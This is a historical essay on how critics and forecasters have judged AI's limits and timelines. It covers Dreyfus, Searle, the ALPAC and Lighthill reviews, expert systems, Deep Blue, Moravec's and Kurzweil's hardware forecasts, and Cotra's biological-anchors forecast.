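Dreyfus's critique infuriated AI researchers. Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus's facts were "almost always wrong". He divided the critique into three claims: AI has a limit somewhere, research had stagnated, and the limit was close.

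Papert answered the first claim by pointing out that people have limits too. A gambler who has never heard of the horse's allergy loses the bet just as the machine does. In Papert's view, Dreyfus had shown at most that computers could not have an infallible, superhuman intelligence. Papert also thought that outsiders who saw stagnation were mistaking a maturing field for a stalled one. He compared AI to aviation, where the first aviators built whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of the 1960s worked on specialised problems and could not have built one alone.

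Papert's reply to the third claim has held up best. Dreyfus had judged all digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade and had never asked what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also tended to treat the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. Arthur Samuel's draughts program did not imitate human thinking, yet it competed well with people who seemed to play by intuition. Deep Blue later did the same in chess, mostly through fast search. Papert was less convincing about stagnation. Within a few years many AI researchers themselves found the problems much harder than they had expected, and the Lighthill report of 1973 gave the British government grounds to cut funding.

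Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and described how a ten-year-old novice beat the program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost the 1967 game in 37 moves, according to *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Greenblatt later remarked that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player, according to CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, so the game was a weak test of the program.

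Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything. That is a fair defence of the sentence about amateur chess. But he had also written that, for programs that use heuristics to cut down the search, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". That forecast failed, because the best human players no longer win games against the best chess programs under normal conditions.

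### What learned networks confirm and refute

Muehlhauser read Dreyfus's paper in 2016 expecting to side with its detractors, but concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and that those who did often misrepresented it.

The later history of symbolic AI supports him. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how researchers spent more than a decade trying to write down common sense. Minsky hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough. But the rules for something as ordinary as how liquids behave either required more common sense to apply or became too complicated for any child to know. The brothers suggested that there might be no theory to write down, and that a child simply learns from years of playing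 with water and sand.

Muehlhauser thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one programmed by the methods of the time. This reading is generous, because in a 1967 article, which Papert quotes, Dreyfus wrote that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". Judged by those words, Dreyfus was right that the methods of the time were inadequate but wrong to rule out digital computers altogether.

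Shannon, whom Dreyfus cited as the one researcher who understood the problem, had been more cautious than Dreyfus. In 1961 he said only that translation and pattern recognition "may" need a different type of computer, one that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks work that way, but they run on digital computers. The computer follows explicit rules for adjusting the network's parameters during training, but nobody has to write rules for the task itself. The first step of Dreyfus's argument left out this possibility.

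The circle of context also proved manageable. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, which it adjusts over many layers. In each layer, it calculates how strongly the other available words bear on each word and changes that word's numbers accordingly, so it doesn't have to settle one word before considering the next. In "she sat on the bank and watched the boats", the representation of "watched" can draw on both "bank" and "sat", and that of "boats" on all three. Training determines which words count as relevant, and nobody has to list the possible meanings of "bank".

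These networks support Dreyfus's view of skill but refute his forecast about computers. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that nobody can put such skill into rules, because too many variables continuously affect one another. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) concludes that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, defined as rules that are only implicit in a system but still cause its behaviour. On that definition, machines can have the kind of knowledge that Dreyfus thought they would lack.

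Dreyfus and Dreyfus saw the promise of neural networks in 1988, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do. A number sequence in an IQ test has many possible continuations, and people merely agree on which one is sensible. A designer can build that preference into a network, but the network will then have only the designer's common sense, limited to the cases the designer foresaw. They suggested that a network might require human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to share the human sense of what is reasonable.

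Language models have no bodies, yet they generalise well enough for people to mistake them for humans in conversation, so the brothers' requirement of a body was too strict for language. One likely reason is that people with bodies and needs wrote the training text, which therefore contains much of their sense of what matters. Physical skill is a better test of the brothers' idea, because far less of it is written down. *Transforming Agency* (2024) describes work that connects language models to robots and notes that this brings AI much closer to the embodied view of mind that Dreyfus defended.

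Some of his successors now raise a different objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) concedes that neural networks avoid the problem with rules, but objects that they calculate relevance "rather than *caring* about it". Even if true, this objection does not identify a task that the networks will fail.

### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which native speakers take for fluent answers. The person still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rule, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding.

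The usual reply is that the person is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that a person who memorised the rule book and left the room would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the memorised program might understand Chinese even though the person carrying it out does not. No experiment could settle this, since both sides expect the room to give the same answers.

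Searle's conclusion applies to every digital computer, whatever its program, but not to every machine, because he regarded the brain as a machine that understands. He assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so his argument sets no limit on what computers can do. A machine could meet the definition of HLMI without understanding anything in Searle's sense. *A Perspective on Large Language Models, Intelligent Machines, and Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) cites the Chinese room in a critique of claims that language models are intelligent. It also includes the objection that people, unlike these models, learn without vast amounts of data. That difference is measurable, and an AI system could one day overcome it.

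### A proof that learning to be human is intractable

A recent argument does concern performance and includes a theorem. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. They ask whether anyone could find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

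They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with perfect data and any learning method, present or future. A situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits, so a larger *n* allows more complex situations. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that people might display in situation *s*. Ingenia can draw examples of situations paired with human behaviour from a distribution *D*, which fixes how often each pair occurs. From these examples she must find a program *A*, within a given size limit, such that

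Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

*A* must choose a humanlike behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would. If two of ten possible behaviours are humanlike, guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and *A* must do slightly better. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Ingenia also does not have to succeed every time she tries.

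Van Rooij and colleagues argue that even this undemanding problem is intractable, which means that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable:

1. Perfect-vs-Chance supplies strings labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which.
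2. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia's fast method cannot exist.

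They conclude that any AI built "within the next few decades or so" is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that rigorous testing would expose systems that seem humanlike as "decoys". They say the same of single abilities such as language and perception, because these are also general and must cope with an unlimited range of situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because anyone who could quickly build and combine the parts would have solved the whole problem.

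Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the flaw is in the second step of the proof. Ingenia's task is described with *D* as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows *D* to be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that no human population would produce. A method might learn quickly from human behaviour and still fail on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows that no method learns everything quickly, which computer scientists already knew.

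Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. To show how much this matters, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would also show that no computer can learn to classify those photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

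Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem, which is only slightly better than chance. This also conflicts with ordinary experience, because a language model that continues an English sentence sensibly does far better than one picking words at random. The example counts against their account of current AI, but it does not refute the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations become ever more complex.

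Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible, and leaves open whether someone could repair the proof. A repaired proof would apply to future learning methods as well as present ones, so it would be much stronger than the claim that language models have reached a limit. It would need a precise mathematical description of humanlike behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in assumptions that make some learning methods suit particular kinds of data. Networks designed for images, for example, learn quickly from photographs because their structure matches the way photographs are organised. A proof would have to rule out any structure that could do the same for human behaviour.

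## Official reviews, expert systems and computer chess, 1966 to 1997

While philosophers argued about what machines could ever do, governments had to decide whether to keep funding the research. An American committee reviewed machine translation in 1966, and a British mathematician reviewed AI as a whole in 1973.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed in a sentence, and the machine printed "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The vocabulary was only 250 words, but Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, wrote in the *New York Times* that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number it could store. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that machines might be translating in important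 fields of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years".

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explains how the program worked. Its dictionary held word stems and endings, each with at most two English equivalents and a set of codes that called up one of six rules. It translated *vyelyichyina ugla*, "magnitude of angle", in three steps:

1. It looked up *vyelyichyina*, which had only one equivalent, and copied out "magnitude".
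2. It looked up the stem *ugl-*, which could mean "coal" or "angle". The rule for this stem was to check the code on the next entry, the ending *-a*, and that code selected "angle".
3. The ending *-a* could become "of" or nothing. Its rule was to look for a certain code on the entry before it. The code was missing, so the program put "of" in front of "angle".

The rules took account only of neighbouring words. The demonstration used just over 60 sentences, with no negatives, questions or compound sentences. The team had written some of the codes to suit particular sentences. When the Georgetown researchers received money for a full-scale project in 1956, they studied this coding for a few months and gave it up. The systems Dostert had forecast had not appeared when his deadline passed in 1959.

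The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel thought that adding more words and rules to a program would never be enough for high-quality automatic translation. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) gives the example of a story in which little John finds his lost toy box, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know that this pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. The surrounding words do not mention sizes, so a program that uses only a dictionary and a grammar cannot choose between the two meanings. A programmer could add a rule that "in the pen" always means a playpen, but it would fail on "the ink was in the pen".

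Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. He also warned of the "80% fallacy", the mistake of thinking that a program is nearly finished once it removes most of the ambiguity in a text. The remaining 20% takes many times the effort of the first 80%.

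Bar-Hillel was right that good automatic translation was out of reach for the foreseeable future. But he also wrote that no "imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen", and he was quite certain that machine translation would "never approach" the quality of qualified translators, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962). Both claims turned out to be wrong. Language models handle the sentence about the pen easily, because they have learned the relative sizes of boxes and pens from text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia. The 1962 article also described the view, which proved correct, that the field was at an impasse and would probably need "a radical change in the whole approach" to get out of it.

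The US agencies paying for the research set up a committee in 1964 under John Pierce, who had asked Minsky how long he would have to wait to collect on his bets. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC (1966), found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human correction, and that none was likely to do so soon. In its samples, one program turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and another left readers to choose between "onion" and "bow". The committee cited a test that compared people reading machine translations with people reading human ones:

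| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physics, uncorrected | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected by an editor | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, uncorrected | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
| Earth sciences, corrected by an editor | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

Nor did the machines save money. The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside translators charged $33.

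Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, finds several faults in the committee's work. It considered only what American agencies needed from Russian texts. It said the government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related subjects, but Hutchins puts the spending on American translation research nearer $12 or $13 million. It also unfairly compared the output of 1964 with the more readable output of 1954, which came from a program that Dostert's team had built around its own test sentences. Hutchins still agrees that the translations were poor and the scepticism justified.

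The committee made a more careful forecast than Bar-Hillel did. It called a sudden success "very unlikely" but did not rule one out, and it recommended further research on language for its scientific value. The government nevertheless stopped most of its funding for machine translation for about twenty years. Peter Toma, who had founded the company behind one of the prototypes in ALPAC's samples, went on to build Systran. The Air Force adopted it in 1970, so some readers evidently found rough translations useful.

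### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI funding, and researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an independent review. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him initial guidance. The council published his survey with several replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

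Lighthill supported work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain and mind. He condemned the general research meant to connect them, which he labelled "building robots", though it included chess programs and a program that conversed about toy blocks. He blamed its disappointments mainly on the combinatorial explosion. Programs avoided it only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and that knowledge did not help with other subjects. A general-purpose problem solver seemed to him "as remote as ever".

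Lighthill's survey also describes letters from some respected scientists, who wrote that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported the opposite view, that nobody should expect general systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and none had appeared by the time it ended. His predictions about specific tasks were less accurate. Recognising handwriting seemed to him "completely out of reach", but machines were reading handwritten cheques for banks in the 1990s.

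The replies mostly defended the purpose of the research. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into how any intelligent mechanism might operate. Donald Michie of Edinburgh compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight, and complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers. McCarthy answered in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it.

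These are reasonable objections to Lighthill's account of the field, but they do little to weaken his forecast. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, which a general system would have to do. McCarthy conceded that colleagues had several times invented a general scheme, believed it could hold any human knowledge, and published predictions based on that belief.

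*Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that British funding for basic AI research soon dried up. The Edinburgh department was already quarrelling over administration and access to computers, and one of its leading members, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, sided with Lighthill. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA also cut its support and began to require military uses.

Historians often call the years after 1973 the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the label. He found that the AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. A few large laboratories lost funding while the field as a whole expanded.

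### Expert systems

Lighthill had observed that programs worked when they contained detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. In the 1980s companies began to sell such programs, called expert systems. An expert system combines if-then rules, which programmers usually write after interviewing specialists, with a general procedure for applying the rules.

The best-known example, R1, completed customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. A toy version might have three rules:

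1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If a part needs a slot and every cabinet is full, add a cabinet.
3. If two cabinets have no cable between them, add a cable.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose only cabinet is full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the program adds a controller. The controller needs a slot, so rule 2 applies and the program adds a cabinet. The new cabinet makes rule 3 apply. After that no rule applies, and the order is complete. The program can also explain its answer by listing the rules it used.

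R1 was saving Digital an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by 1988, with 500 more in development, and estimated its savings at $10 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions during the 1980s.

The same design made these systems brittle, meaning they failed badly on cases their developers had not foreseen. If Digital introduced a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 would still add a second, useless controller. The rule does not include the reason a drive needs a controller, so the program cannot detect the mistake. Someone has to rewrite the rule and then check how the new version interacts with the others. A system with 1,000 rules has 499,500 pairs of rules that might conflict. Expert systems did not learn from their errors, so people had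 to keep correcting the rules, and by the early 1990s even R1 had become too expensive to maintain.

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would use many processors at once to reason logically and would converse in ordinary language. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored much of the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. The Japanese engineers built parallel computers and software for them, but ordinary commercial machines improved so quickly that the special hardware found few users. The project ended without the conversational computers its planners had promised. Faster logical reasoning was of limited use because people still had to write down everything the machine was to reason about.

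The other project, Cyc, was an attempt to write down everyday knowledge. Douglas Lenat started it at the American consortium in 1984 because he thought expert systems were brittle without common sense. In one of his examples, a medical program given a description of a rusty car might diagnose measles. His team set out to enter facts by hand, such as that people stay dead once they die. He hoped that after about ten years Cyc would contain enough to learn the rest by reading. By 2017 it held more than 20 million rules and facts, which had taken well over a thousand person-years of work. It had found some commercial uses, but people were still entering knowledge by hand. Cyc was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had dismissed, and its history supports his view that one would be hard to write.

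### Did researchers promise human-level AI again?

Muehlhauser finds little support for the common claim that AI researchers, after promising human-level machines in the 1960s and failing, made the same promise in the 1980s. In a collection of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI, only three date from between 1971 and 1992. Two came from the roboticist Hans Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on trends in computing power, which had little to do with expert systems. The collection may be missing some forecasts, and Muehlhauser calls the evidence mixed.

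Statements from the time support the same conclusion. In 1982 *Fortune* magazine asked whether AI was close to a breakthrough, but most of the article described how hard it was to make even simple programs work. Patrick Winston of MIT told the magazine that he feared "romantic expectations" and great disappointment. Two years later Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior researcher, said that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

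Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984. The moderator, Drew McDermott, warned that excessive expectations might "eventually result in disaster" and urged his colleagues to discipline themselves and educate the public. He gave no date, but three years later the market for specialised AI computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed because ordinary workstations could run the same programs for less. The second winter is therefore useful evidence about overselling a product, but it is very little help in judging how well researchers forecast human-level AI.

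### Deep Blue

In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy mentioned a £250 bet that chess programs would be much better by 1978. He lost it when David Levy, a Scottish chess master, beat the best program that year. McCarthy also thought better search alone would not produce a master, and that a program would have to recognise patterns on the board and reason about "chess ideas", as people do. But programs reached master level in the 1980s mostly by searching faster, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½.

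Such programs use a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate who is ahead at the point where they stop looking. A very simple one is

score = 9*Q* + 5*R* + 3*B* + 3*N* + *P*,

where each letter is the number of queens, rooks, bishops, knights or pawns the program has, minus the number its opponent has. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 features, including the safety of the king and the open lines available to the rooks. IBM's engineers chose the features and set most of their weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

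The program then assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose the replies to move A lead to scores of +3 and −5, and the replies to move B lead to 0 and +1. The opponent would answer A with the reply that scores −5 and B with the one that scores 0, so the program plays B. If it has examined B first, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the −5, whatever the other replies are worth. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program look up to twice as far ahead with the same amount of computation.

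Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With 35 legal moves in each position, that is enough to look a little over three moves ahead for each player without pruning, and nearly seven with perfect pruning. Simon and Newell had expected a computer to be chess champion by 1967 because they thought humanlike judgement about which moves to consider would make up for slow hardware. Nobody managed to write that judgement down, and a computer did not beat the world champion until thirty years after their date, when hardware was fast enough to do without most of it.

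Lighthill had written that in the chess programs of his day "the intelligence contribution is human" and the computer supplied speed and reliability. This was still a fair description of Deep Blue in 1997. Its evaluation function worked only for chess. Its search method works for other games with exact rules, but someone has to write a new evaluation function for each game, and the method does not help with a task like drafting Simon's sick-leave policy.

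### Moravec's paradox

Deep Blue could not pick up a chess piece, so a member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, read the computer's moves from a screen and made them on the board. Moravec had pointed out in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was easier to give a computer an adult's skill at draughts than a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

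Lighthill reported in his 1973 survey that the best chess programs played like experienced club players, while robots needed large amounts of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes. Engineers were struggling to give robots even the coordination of eye and limb that an octopus can learn.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with many mistakes, so a machine can compete with them more easily.

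The form in which a computer receives a problem also matters. A chess program is given an exact list of the pieces and their squares, whereas a camera supplies brightness values that change with every shadow. Sutherland thought robots were worth building because they exposed how much processing people do without noticing before they give a problem to a computer. McCarthy made a similar point about aircraft. Automatic systems could already land a plane by following radio signals to a clear, straight runway, but landing on a dirt strip would require finding the strip by sight, telling it apart from a road, and avoiding potholes and cows.

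The founders of AI had tended to judge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes an educated adult. By that measure, chess is among the hardest tasks and recognising a cow is among the easiest, but hand-written programs mastered chess first.

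## Dates worked out from computing power, 1988 to 2020

Moravec also used the comparison between seeing and computing to predict when machines would match people. He estimated how much computation a brain does, projected the falling price of computing, and found the year when a machine that powerful would become affordable. Anyone who disagrees with one of his numbers can substitute another and see how far the date moves, which isn't possible with Simon's or Minsky's forecasts.

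Moravec came to the idea as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, when he found the laboratory's computer far too slow to compare the pictures from two cameras as they arrived. His supervisor, McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field only needed better theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls first estimating in 1974 that the brain performs about a trillion (10¹²) operations a second, a million times as many as the machines AI researchers were using. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million of Intel's new chips, but nobody started one.

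### From the retina to a date

For *Mind Children* in 1988, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Researchers knew roughly what it does, and robot vision programs did something similar, so the two could serve as a conversion rate between nerve tissue and computing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives a revised version of the calculation:

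1. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.
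4. Humanlike machines will make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS to work with in 1998, so computers had to become about 200,000 times as powerful, which is nearly 18 doublings.

Computing power had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. At those rates, computers starting from 500 MIPS would have enough power to match human intelligence in 2033, 2024 and 2016, respectively. Moravec predicted the 2020s.

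The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the one from the retina to the whole brain. In 1988 he scaled up by the number of neurons and arrived at 10¹³ operations a second, which *The Universal Robot* equates to ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. He later scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate tenfold. Anders Sandberg, in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), thought the flat, specialised retina was a poor guide to the rest of the brain and counted signals instead. He assumed that the cortex has 10⁸ groups of neurons, each linked to about 1% of the others, which gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link, the total is 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's later figure. Moravec replied that the result of the computation matters, "not the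 fuss in doing it".

A hundredfold error would delay the forecast date by only 7 to 13 years, because it amounts to fewer than seven doublings.

Moravec also used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Its chess chips matched a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of that estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply one thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third or a three-hundredth would have been equally plausible.

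### Vinge and Kurzweil

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his forecast largely on the same hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He reported that most participants at a workshop the year before had agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's power in ten to forty years. A minority thought that single neurons might do far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion, enough to make the forecast wrong. Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought humanlike machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

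The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a larger estimate for the brain. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he put it at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, which is 200 for each of its hundred trillion connections, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in about twenty years. His book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that a "singularity", a profound break in human history, would come in 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the arithmetic behind the second date:

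1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world will spend $10¹² a year on computing, enough for 10⁹ such machines. Each year's production will therefore add 10²⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10²⁶. A year's production will then have a billion times the capacity of all those brains.

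AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil gives no reason why the singularity should come when machine capacity reaches a billion times human capacity rather than in the early 2030s, when the two would be equal. His date of 2045 therefore depends on an arbitrary threshold.

The three men's dates are close together, but this is only weak evidence that the dates are right. Vinge relied on Moravec's estimates, and Muehlhauser writes that many of the forecasts in his collection came from a "tight-knit group of futurists" of the 1990s.

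The dates of some of their forecasts have passed, including several about hardware alone. The table also includes Moravec's forecasts about robots, from *Rise of the Robots*, and a list of Kurzweil's dates from Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil It Will Be Everything*.

| Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec (1988): 10¹³ operations a second from a $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Came true by 2004 |
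| Moravec (1998): 10¹⁴ operations a second in a home computer | Before 2030 | Roughly true of graphics processors |
| Moravec: person-sized robots with the mind of a lizard do household chores | 2010 | Did not happen on time |
| Moravec: robots as intelligent as people | 2040 | Not yet due |
| Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet due |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ calculations a second for $1,000 | 2020 | Did not happen on time |
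| Kurzweil: computers simulate an entire human brain | 2025 | Did not happen on time |
| Kurzweil: a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Short versions passed |

Moravec's hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics processor that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, does about 8 × 10¹³ calculations a second at ordinary precision, and several times as many at the lower precision that neural networks can use. Kurzweil was less accurate. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares his 1999 forecast for that year with an Apple desktop computer costing over $10,000, and finds the machine about a thousand times too slow. A computer full of graphics processors would have come closer but still fallen short.

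In *Mind Children*, Moravec's 2010 date was for the supercomputer, and he expected machines to take about fifty years to surpass people in every important way. The book has an undeserved reputation for a failed forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), for example, lists him as having predicted AGI for 2010.

Kurzweil's Turing test forecast is harder to score. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's version of the test, which on a plain reading fulfils the forecast several years early. But Kurzweil thought passing would show intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans", which a short chat cannot establish. He also expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain as scanners improved, whereas GPT-4.5 learned from text.

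### Cotra's biological anchors

Moravec had estimated the computation needed to *run* a humanlike mind, but by 2020 the computation needed to *train* one was the more pressing question. A brain that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ in thirty years, or about a billion seconds. OpenAI used roughly that much computation to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, yet GPT-3 was far below human level. Neural networks evidently needed far more computation to learn than a person does.

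Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report forecasting "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train using *biological anchors*, which are guesses based on living things. Some anchors assume a network as powerful as the human brain and estimate how much training it would need to handle tasks that last seconds, weeks or years. Longer tasks require more computation because the network has to run for longer before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. The largest anchor is all the computation done by all animal brains during evolution, nearly all of them belonging to tiny worms. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* gives this as about 10⁴¹ operations, though some accounts say 10⁴⁵. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible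 she found it.

She then forecast the growth of *effective compute*, which depends on how much companies are willing to spend, how much computation a dollar buys and how efficiently algorithms use it. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the computation is worth as much as twice as many chips. If the training needs 10ᴳ times the effective compute available in 2020, and effective compute grows by a factor of *r* each year, then

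year = 2020 + *G* / log₁₀ *r*.

Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022). Other accounts of the report give its median as 2050 or 2053. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040.

### The number that was most wrong

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares these assumptions with what happened, using a 2025 review by John Crox and data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, instead of the 3.6-fold her assumptions implied.

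Alexander puts the gap in 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, so *G* = 12. The formula then shows how much each assumption matters:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cotra's figures | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 2033 |
| All figures corrected | 10.7× | 2032 |

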